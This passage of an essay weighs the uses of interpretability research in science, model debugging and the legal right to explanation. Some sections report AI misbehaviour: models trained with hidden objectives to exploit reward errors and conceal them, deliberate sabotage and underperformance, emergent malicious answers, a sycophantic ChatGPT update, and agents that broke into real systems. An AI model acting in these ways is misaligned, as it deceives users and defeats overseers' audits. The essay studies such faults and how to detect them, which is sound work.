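| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47% correct. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this gain, but its counts imply at least 0.32 across the 13 concepts, so the gain is less certain than reported.

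A bigger problem is that the grandmasters had no control group. When the team taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they also trained a copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and that copy improved much less. Without a similar comparison for the grandmasters, it's hard to rule out that studying a dozen strange plans led them to look for strange plans in general, without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think grandmasters are less prone to it, since they search for non-obvious ideas anyway. They call the study a proof of concept.

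One puzzle illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The natural move brings a bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop to a different square, which provokes the opponent into pushing a pawn, and then retreats it to the central square. The pawn move leaves the enemy king slightly exposed, and several moves later White can sacrifice the queen, the strongest piece, for a long-term advantage. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

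Nobody could say precisely what the concept was. Schut and colleagues offer descriptions but warn that these may not capture it. The grandmasters learned from positions and good moves, which chess programs have been giving players for decades. AlphaZero's internals added a way to pick out positions that seemed to call for the same idea. Choosing positions this way clearly helped the earlier version of AlphaZero, but the experiment can't show how much it helped the grandmasters. The study still produced one of the better results of its kind. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) includes it in a short list of interpretability findings that led to a concrete, tested use.

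### Features in protein and genome models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to fill in missing amino acids much as a text model learns to predict words. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of one such model, ESM-2, and turned the 320 neurons in each layer into 10,240 features. To find out what the features meant, they compared them with curators' labels for the parts of known proteins in the Swiss-Prot database.

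They scored each match by precision *p*, the share of a feature's activations that fall inside regions with a given label, and recall *r*, the share of those regions in which the feature fires at least once. The combined score is

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

and a match had to score above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. At best, 2,548 features in a layer passed, covering up to 143 of the 433 kinds of label they tried. Among single neurons, at most 46 passed, covering 15 kinds. The contrast is less dramatic as a proportion, about 25% of features against 14% of neurons, because there are 32 times as many features. But the features do cover a far wider range of biology.

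Simon and Zou also shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure. None of the resulting features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, although hundreds still matched individual amino acids. This is good evidence that the biological features come from what the model learned and not from the autoencoder or the raw sequences. But matching features to Swiss-Prot concepts can't identify new biology, because it only measures agreement with labels already in the database.

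Anything new would be among the features without labels, which make up more than 80% of the total, or in cases where a feature and the database disagree. Simon and Zou found one feature that fires on a short pattern called a Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and they found the motif listed for the remaining protein in another database, InterPro. The feature revealed a real gap in Swiss-Prot, but other biologists had already recorded the missing fact. A different feature suggested where certain enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, in proteins for which Swiss-Prot lists no binding sites. Those suggestions may be new, but no laboratory has confirmed them, and Simon and Zou say they need further validation.

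Later work on proteins has a similar mix of known and new findings. The 2026 study *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examined what lets nanobodies, a kind of small antibody, withstand heat. The features found in the model matched known causes, such as chemical bonds that hold the chain together, and also pointed to some amino acids that nobody had linked to stability before. Those amino acids are candidates for experiments. The team still relied heavily on experts to interpret each feature by hand.

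Evo 2 is a language model for DNA. Its developers reported that one of its features, number 19,746, responds to prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome. Biologists already knew about prophages, but rediscovering them was impressive for a model trained without labels. *LAMBDA*, a 2026 benchmark for finding prophages, tested how well the feature works as a detector. On some genomes it activated cleanly in the right places, and on others its signal was noisy or it activated where there was no prophage. On a correlation measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the feature averaged 0.636 and a classifier built on the same model averaged 0.680. The classifier is therefore slightly better for finding prophages, but the feature is more useful to someone who doesn't yet know what the model has learned to recognise.

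### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, an AI neuroscience company, trained a model called Pleiades on human DNA, including these fragments, and on methylation, the chemical tags that help control which genes are active. The company then trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample, using data from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis. Prima Mente wanted to know which of many possible signals the classifier was using so it could choose what to test in the laboratory.

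In Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026), the start-up's researchers first trained probes on Pleiades's activations and found that the probes could accurately read both the methylation and the length of each DNA fragment. To find out whether the classifier used this information, they trained a sparse autoencoder and estimated how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

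To test the idea without Pleiades, they built a logistic regression, the kind of points-based model used in credit scoring, from fragment length alone. They calculated seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate variables, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful. They did the same with methylation and with estimates of which cell types the DNA came from. They then tested all the models on 25 people from a separate group.

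The results below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Variables used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

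Fragment length looks best of the three, but with only 25 people the intervals are very wide and overlap substantially. The combined model scored 0.51 on data from people with Parkinson's disease, so it doesn't seem to detect brain damage in general.

Cancer researchers already use fragment length for early detection. Applying it systematically to Alzheimer's was new, according to Goodfire. No laboratory has established why the disease would change the length of the fragments. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, a post announcing new investment, calls the result the first major finding in natural science to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks). The company's research page calls it an early proof of concept, which fits the evidence better.

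### Sullivan's link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan distinguishes understanding a model from using it to understand some other phenomenon. She argues that the second depends on evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, and she calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

Her first example is a simulation simple enough to run with coins on a checkerboard. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined two groups of people who each want at least 30% of their neighbours to be from their own group, and who move if fewer are. After enough moves, the board becomes segregated. Anyone can understand this model completely, and it shows how segregation could arise without anyone wanting a segregated neighbourhood. But it can't show why any actual city is segregated without evidence that people there move for this reason.

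Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque, of which only the first has a strong link to the thing it is supposed to explain. It identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already have plenty of evidence connecting the look of a mole with the disease, so they can learn from the patterns the network finds. The second predicts diseases from medical records, but it had unexpected trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, probably because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups. This suggests that the network was partly tracking what doctors decide to test for. The third guessed from dating-site photographs whether people were gay or straight, with striking accuracy. Its makers offered this as support for a theory about hormones in the womb, although they acknowledged that the network also picked up on grooming and on how people pose.

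In the Alzheimer's study, the evidence gets weaker at each step from the model to the disease. There is good evidence that the classifier relies on features that track fragment length, and some evidence, from 25 people, that length helps to identify patients outside the original group. There is no evidence yet that the disease causes the difference in length. Suppose the patients' blood had waited longer before processing than the healthy volunteers' blood, and the delay had changed the fragments. The classifier would still work and the nine features would still be real, but nobody would have learned anything about Alzheimer's from them. The separate test group makes such a flaw less likely but doesn't rule it out, because both groups could share it. Goodfire acknowledges this "interpretability-to-biology gap" and says that closing it will take experiments.

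Sullivan's argument is awkward for defenders of interpretability research because she concludes that opacity isn't the main obstacle. If the link is strong, people can learn from a model without examining its inner workings. But it is hard to gather evidence for a link without knowing what the model has learned to detect. If researchers find that Pleiades is using fragment length, for example, a laboratory can test that feature. The skin cancer network didn't need the same kind of examination because doctors already knew that appearance was what mattered. In later work, Sullivan says that the higher-level features a model relies on are what matter, and sparse autoencoders and probes are meant to find such features. She also argues, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, that more serious consequences of error raise the standard for both outside evidence and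 transparency. A blood test that could wrongly tell a healthy person she has dementia would have to meet a high standard for both.

In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) does not accept her comparison with simple models like Schelling's. Jensen treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which describe a pattern in observations without giving the mechanism behind it, as a tide table does. On that view, a trained network gives a scientist a good description of the data, but that description still needs explaining, however good the link is.

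### When a model can state its results

All of this assumes that the knowledge is available only inside the model. In 2026, AI systems also produced new mathematical results as finished proofs, written in a formal language that a program can check step by step. The second premise, though not false, isn't needed here, because a mathematician can accept such a theorem and study its proof to learn why it is true without knowing anything about the activations that led to it.

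Something similar can happen in biology. Genes with related functions often sit near each other in bacterial DNA. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* (2025) uses this pattern by giving Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, a stretch of DNA as a prompt and having it write a new gene to go with it. A laboratory can make the gene and test whether it works, and that experiment is the same whether or not anyone knows which features were active when the model wrote the sequence.

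AlphaZero outputs moves and evaluations, and the Alzheimer's classifier outputs a probability, neither of which explains what the model has learned. Studying a model's internals is most useful in cases like these, especially where outside checks are slow. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* (2025) notes that curators of one standard database had recorded only about 350 short functional patterns in proteins, because finding each one in the laboratory takes so much work. A method that picks promising candidates would be valuable there even if many turned out to be wrong.

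But candidates can also come from sources other than a model's internals. Once someone suggests fragment length, ordinary statistics can test it on the same data. The Alzheimer's study tested it this way, using logistic regressions for all of the models in the table above. An analyst who had never heard of sparse autoencoders could have tried each of the three types of signal and arrived at the same ranking. She would have needed the idea of fragment length, but she would have found it in the cancer literature, or perhaps by asking a chatbot trained on that literature. She could also have treated the classifier as a black box, changed the fragment lengths in its input and checked whether the diagnosis changed. Goodfire compared types of signal but did not compare methods for finding the signal.

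Orgad and colleagues complain that many interpretability studies have the same gap, lacking a rigorous comparison with other approaches. They point to a benchmark on which prompting and further training often steered language models better than methods that use the models' internals. The *LAMBDA* test did make a direct comparison, and the feature came second. The label that Simon and Zou's feature recovered was already in InterPro, found by an existing method.

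A fair test would give two teams the same biological data and the same budget for experiments. One team would choose which candidates to test by reading a model's internals, and the other by using conventional statistics and an AI assistant's suggestions. Suppose there are 2,000 candidates, 20 of them are real, and the laboratory can afford to test 50. Choosing 50 at random would find an average of 0.5 real effects. If the first team found ten, it would have done far better than chance, but the result would favor interpretability only if the second team found fewer.

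## Finding and fixing faults in models

An engineer whose model keeps making mistakes has a more immediate reason to look inside it than a biologist does. Her work has three stages: detecting a fault, diagnosing its cause, and repairing it without doing new damage.

Suppose a model that reads invoices gets one total in fifty wrong. A clerk can detect this by checking the answers against the invoices. An engineer might suspect that the model takes the last number on the page for the total, and test her guess by moving the total to the middle. If she is right, she can train the model on invoices that end with some other number, then check that it still reads dates and addresses correctly. None of this requires examining the model's internals. Debugging is harder when nobody has noticed the errors or the engineer has no idea what to try, and most arguments for using internals to debug models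 are about one of those situations.

The need for this work plainly doesn't depend on catastrophe. The disagreement is about how often internals help.

### Source tags and hospital markers

One of the best-known early successes was the discovery that a classifier recognised horses partly by using a source tag in the photographs. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two models trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did well on horses in the usual tests. The team then used an attribution method that works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels, producing a heat map of what mattered. The map for one model, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider, while the map for the other, an older kind of classifier, highlighted the bottom left corner, where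 about a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag.

Nobody had noticed the tags, and ordinary testing couldn't expose the fault because the test photographs had them too. The team confirmed the diagnosis by editing pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs sharply lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from car to horse.

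The neural network also had a fault. It recognised some aeroplanes by the padding that developers add at the borders of a picture to make it square, which was mostly plain blue in pictures of aeroplanes. People missed this even after inspecting heat maps for all 20 categories of object, because there were too many maps for them to spot the pattern. The team found it with software that sorts heat maps into groups of similar ones.

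Medical models can have the same kind of fault. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks to detect COVID-19 from chest X-rays, following the methods of several published systems. The 408 positive images came from scientific publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. The networks could therefore use any difference between the two sources, rather than signs of the disease, to classify an image. They lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain.

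That drop revealed the fault without using the model's internals. To diagnose it, the team made saliency maps, which sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted arrows, image edges and the markers that label the patient's left or right side. They then swapped the markers between positive and negative X-rays. A marker typical of the positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the swaps changed the output more than swapping random patches of the same size.

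DeGrave and colleagues argue that testing at a new hospital isn't enough, because some shortcuts work there too. For example, their networks could tell a patient's sex from X-rays in both collections. If men make up more of the positive cases in both, a network that partly detects men will look accurate in both. They conclude that developers should have to examine what a medical model relies on before doctors use it.

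People can also look for shortcuts in the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes "shortcut detectives", classifiers that each respond to one possible shortcut, such as image sharpness. If a detective can separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the data contain that shortcut. The detectives found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in one public COVID-19 collection and none in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This method needs no access to a diagnostic model, but somebody has to think of each shortcut first.

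### Faults that nobody suspects

Lapuschkin's and DeGrave's teams were experts who followed up each heat map with experiments. Most users of an explanation tool will do less. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling models that identify dog breeds. They saw photographs, the model's answers and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale.

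When the team trained the model on wrong labels, the median rating was 1 or 2, depending on the type of heat map. But the testers mostly rejected this model because its answers were wrong, and paid little attention to the maps. When the model relied on the background of the photographs, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. Most testers noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended the model.

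"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" found that several attribution methods produced nearly the same picture after the weights in a trained network's upper layers were replaced with random numbers. Those methods therefore can't reveal faults in those layers.

A larger experiment tested what happens when people don't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They warned one group about possible shortcuts and told the other group nothing. Some participants saw heat maps (SmoothGrad), some saw scores for how much the output depended on named concepts (TCAV), some saw the training examples that had influenced the output most, and some saw only the model's answers. These are the median ratings, again from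 1 to 5:

| Explanation shown | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. Among people who had no warning, the explanations lowered the faulty model's rating from 4 to 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company wouldn't withdraw a product because its testers were undecided.

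The heat maps also raised false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues compared them with an ideal map that put all the weight on a tag added to the image, using a similarity score with a maximum of 1. On dog photographs, the simplest type of heat map scored 0.71 for a model that relied on the tag and 0.76 for a model that ignored it. A tester reading those maps would have suspected the sound model at least as much as the faulty one.

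*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. Both of Adebayo's studies were also limited to images and to methods that are now several years old. They are strong evidence against relying on ordinary users to discover faults from heat maps, but they don't show what trained auditors could do with newer tools.

### Audits of models with planted faults

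In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams of trained auditors to find out what was wrong with it. The objective was to exploit errors in the system that scored the model's answers during training. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. The comparison is often cited as evidence for studying models' internals, but it doesn't show how much the weights helped, because the three teams could also search the training data for clues.

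Anthropic researchers later gave the same task to an AI agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or faking solutions to programming problems. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then investigated each model with different tools and ended by making ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

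The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which didn't use the target's internals. That tool had another AI model write many varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that used internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models. On the models trained most strongly against admitting anything, they did worse than chat alone by more than three percentage points.

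One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation. On one version of this model, an agent using chat alone found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. Adding a sparse autoencoder raised this to 8, because the agent used features related to regulation to decide what to ask about. But with each of two of the black-box tools, the agent found the behaviour in 15 runs.

Part of the black-box tools' advantage came from how the team planted the faults. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, so they could produce similar documents when given plain text to continue. Training data rarely describes real faults. On the hardest group of models, which had learned from example conversations instead, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

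The agent also made poor use of some evidence. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles. A better investigator might learn more from the same tool, so these results probably understate how useful a model's internals can be.

Internals may matter more when a model actively hides something. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier study in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. By contrast, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic openly, and raised no false alarm about two harmless ones. Most commercial faults involve no concealment.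 If an X-ray model relies on a marker, swapping the markers will reveal it. The case for using internals to detect faults is therefore weaker when deceptive models are set aside, and depends more on faults that are rare or that nobody has thought to test for.

### Tracing broad misbehaviour to a persona

Studying a model's internals has a stronger record in diagnosis. Earlier research had found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported the same effect from training on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

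To find out why bad car advice has this effect, the team trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions before and after training on the bad advice, and chose 1,000 features whose activity had increased. They then steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that most strongly produced misbehaviour.

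The most powerful feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the badly trained models suppressed such answers. The team argues that GPT-4o had learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious character is likely to give bad car advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character, including its other habits.

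A feature found in a model that already misbehaves might describe the misbehaviour without causing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the persona pattern before any misbehaving model exists and compares its effects with those of matched random patterns, which makes it more plausible that the persona is a cause of the misbehaviour.

The feature also gave an early warning. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the toxic persona became noticeably more active once 5% of the examples were bad, but the tests showed no misbehaviour until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. However, the team already knew which feature to watch. When they ranked features without using the test questions, the toxic persona was still among the top hundred, so an engineer without that knowledge would have had about a hundred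 features to check.

The team also trained models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and in that reasoning some of them described themselves as having a "bad boy" persona. Anyone reading it could have guessed much of the explanation without looking inside the models. Access to the internals made it possible to test the guess by adding and removing the persona.

Training the insecure-code model on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its malicious answers to 0.1%. The same amount of good health advice reduced them to 0.5%, although that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Neither repair required examining the model's internals, because the engineers only had to know that the training data were bad.

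Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could measure it automatically, and were comparing two versions of a model separated by a short period of training. A product update often combines many changes, and its developers may not know that anything is wrong.

### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT extremely sycophantic. The model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company gave a fairly candid account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

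Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI's release process did not test for it. The company's tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released it despite the testers' doubts and later called this the wrong decision.

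OpenAI's early diagnosis was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. The company changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

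Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* argues that good debugging tools might have let OpenAI trace the testers' vague impressions to a specific change in behaviour before the release. Goodfire has a commercial interest in this claim and doesn't test it on the April update.

The idea is still plausible. The testers knew that something had changed but couldn't say what, and comparing features before and after an update can suggest an answer, as it did for the toxic persona. OpenAI published that work only two months later, on the same family of models. But a set of questions designed to measure sycophancy would have taken much less work, and OpenAI already had reason to write one, since its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The company also overruled the testers' warning. A chart showing an increase in a "flattery" feature might have persuaded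 managers where a tester's impression did not, or managers might have ignored it because users liked the update.

Studying the model's internals would have helped little with the repair, since OpenAI could restore the old version within about a day. It would be more useful to a company that wanted to remove only the flattery from an update and keep the other improvements.

### When an internal diagnosis counts

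A feature labelled "flattery" could mislead an engineer if it actually tracks politeness or exclamation marks. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internals should meet the ordinary standards of science. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. Other researchers should get the same result, including on unfamiliar inputs. The claim should also predict what the model will do in untested cases.

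One example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish and has to choose a masculine or feminine form. Suppose researchers find a neuron that makes it choose the masculine, and every doctor in their examples is a man. If the neuron responds to doctors, the model is probably relying on a stereotype. But the neuron might respond to men, in which case nothing is wrong. Both explanations fit all the examples, but researchers can distinguish them by testing a sentence in which the doctor is a woman.

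The diagnosis of the horse classifier passed this kind of test. If the classifier relied on the tag, adding the tag to a picture of a car should make it label the car a horse, and it did. A diagnosis based on the flattery feature would need a similar test. An engineer could predict that the updated model will praise a hopeless business plan more than the old version does, and then ask both versions about the plan. Their answers could refute her diagnosis without any further look at the model's internals, which is where the diagnosis came from.

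Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the three standards, and none clearly meets all of them. Probes do best, with a "yes" for reproducibility and a "maybe" for the other two. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, partly because the features they find depend on their training text. In one case, researchers identified a feature for refusing requests in chat conversations, but it did not hold up on ordinary web text.

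Concept bottleneck models are designed to be easier to repair. A model of this kind first estimates concepts that experts have defined, such as the signs of arthritis in a knee X-ray, and then bases its answer on those estimates. A doctor who sees that the model has misjudged a sign can correct it, and the answer changes accordingly. Such corrections by experts significantly improved results on knee X-rays. However, experts have to define and label the concepts for each task, which would be very hard to do for a general chatbot.

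### Root causes after the 2026 break-ins

In 2026, AI agents from several companies broke into real computer systems during security tests, and the companies and outside investigators had to explain why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published that September, covers four cases in which testers told Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

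The UK AI Security Institute investigated a separate case, in which Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the rate of attacks didn't fall when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

A black-box diagnosis like this replay makes it less likely that the model attacked only because nobody had told it the target was real, but it can't show whether the model believed what it was told. If the model still took the scenario for a simulation, its developers need to improve how it judges its surroundings, whereas they need to change something more basic if it would have attacked a target it knew to be real. A reliable probe for whether a model treats its surroundings as real could help distinguish these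 possibilities, provided that researchers first tested it on cases where they knew the answer.

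## The right to an explanation of an automated decision

Someone turned down by a model usually has only a letter, and can't run the model repeatedly to find out why, as an engineer looking for a fault can. In Europe and the United States, that person has a legal right to some kind of explanation, and people often cite this right as a reason to study models' internals. The strength of this reason depends on what companies have to explain, and on whether they could explain it from inputs and outputs alone.

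### What a refused applicant might be asking

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a very simple formula:

score = 530 + 2.5 × annual income in thousands of euros − 20 × late payments in the past two years

The lender approves anyone who scores at least 600. An applicant who earns €40,000 and has paid late twice scores 530 + 100 − 40 = 590, so the lender refuses her.

If she asks how the system works in general, the lender can show her the formula, which is the same for everyone. If she asks why it refused her in particular, the lender has to talk about her own income and payments. Both answers describe causes. She may instead want a justification, which the formula doesn't provide, such as why one late payment should count for as much as €8,000 of income. The lender could point to evidence that people who pay late default more often, and she could reply that a fair lender would ignore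 bills she missed while in hospital.

### Vredenburgh's argument for a right

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a moral right to explanation in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). Banks, employers and public offices make important decisions about people under rules that those people did not choose and often cannot avoid. She argues that people therefore have a strong interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their own interests and values to such institutions. They need to know the rules to plan around them, and they need to know what happened to hold someone to account for a mistake or an unfair rule. Both require explanations, and Vredenburgh argues that the interest is important enough to ground a right to them.

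Given an explanation, the refused applicant might look for a better-paid job before applying again, or she might discover that one of the late payments was her bank's error.

The argument for a right to an explanation does not depend on the risk of catastrophe, or even on the use of AI, because a clerk following a rulebook can leave people just as uninformed about why they were refused. One objection is that a regulator could protect applicants better. It could run thousands of test applications through the model and find flaws that no single applicant could see, and most applicants never ask for an explanation. But the regulator would not know that a late payment on an applicant's record never happened. The argument for an individual right is therefore stronger when the error is in a person's own record than when it is in the model.

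### The GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

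Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The regulation mentions an explanation of "the decision reached" only in its preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR entitled people to a general account of how a system works, but not to the reasons for a particular decision.

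Credit agencies could also argue that they only sell scores and that banks make the decisions. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* describes the case that tested this defence. A lender had refused a man credit because of a score from SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, and he asked SCHUFA about the logic behind the score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the judges did not decide how much the agency then has to explain.

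### The €10 phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided in February of that year, concerned a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator turned down a customer, referred to as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not be relied on to pay.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to say no more than it already had. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal even harder to understand. In October 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The city of Vienna, responsible for enforcing the ruling, declined to do so, saying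 the agency had already explained enough, although the agency had added nothing since the ruling. CK challenged the city's decision in court.

The Viennese court hearing CK's case appointed an expert to say what the agency should hand over. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her on each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

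The CJEU instead held that Article 15 gives people a genuine right to an explanation, both of how the mechanism works and of its result in their case. The explanation must describe, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A company must provide this explanation even if its calculations are complex.

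The agency also can't simply hand over the algorithm. The judges reasoned that the right exists to let people contest decisions, which they can't do with an explanation they can't follow. A complex formula is therefore not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. The judges suggested that the Austrian court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which would state how far different data about CK would have changed the result. The agency would also have to explain why its actual assessment of her differed from the good score it had sent her.

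The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to information if disclosing it would reveal a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would expose a secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the applicant's and decides how much she may see, though she should not be refused everything. The commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) welcomes this as a first step, but notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn how much weight an agency gives each item of information.

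Part of CK's original problem was that she had good reason to think the explanation was false. The word "actually" in the CJEU's answer means that an explanation must be faithful, but the answer does not give her the expert's list of other people's scores or any other way to test it. In practice, she depends on an authority or a court to examine what she can't see.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU added a second right in its AI Act. A person can ask a company or public body to explain what role a high-risk AI system played in a decision about her and what the main elements of that decision were (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The systems covered include those for credit scoring, hiring, grading students and deciding on public benefits. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm her health, safety or fundamental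 rights.

Article 86 has applied since August 2026, even though the EU postponed much of the Act that July. The amending regulation, as published on EUR-Lex, moves the rules for high-risk systems in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for this group, but keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, lists no exception for it.

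It is less clear whether anyone can use this right yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in Section 1 of Chapter III, which does not apply until the end of 2027. A lender could argue that until then it has no "high-risk" system to explain. An applicant could answer that the article refers to systems listed in an annex, that the list already exists, and that lawmakers chose not to change this article's date when they changed others. The part of the preamble that explains the new dates does not address the conflict. A lender with an older system might also try to rely on the grace period for systems already on the market, which lasts until their design changes significantly.

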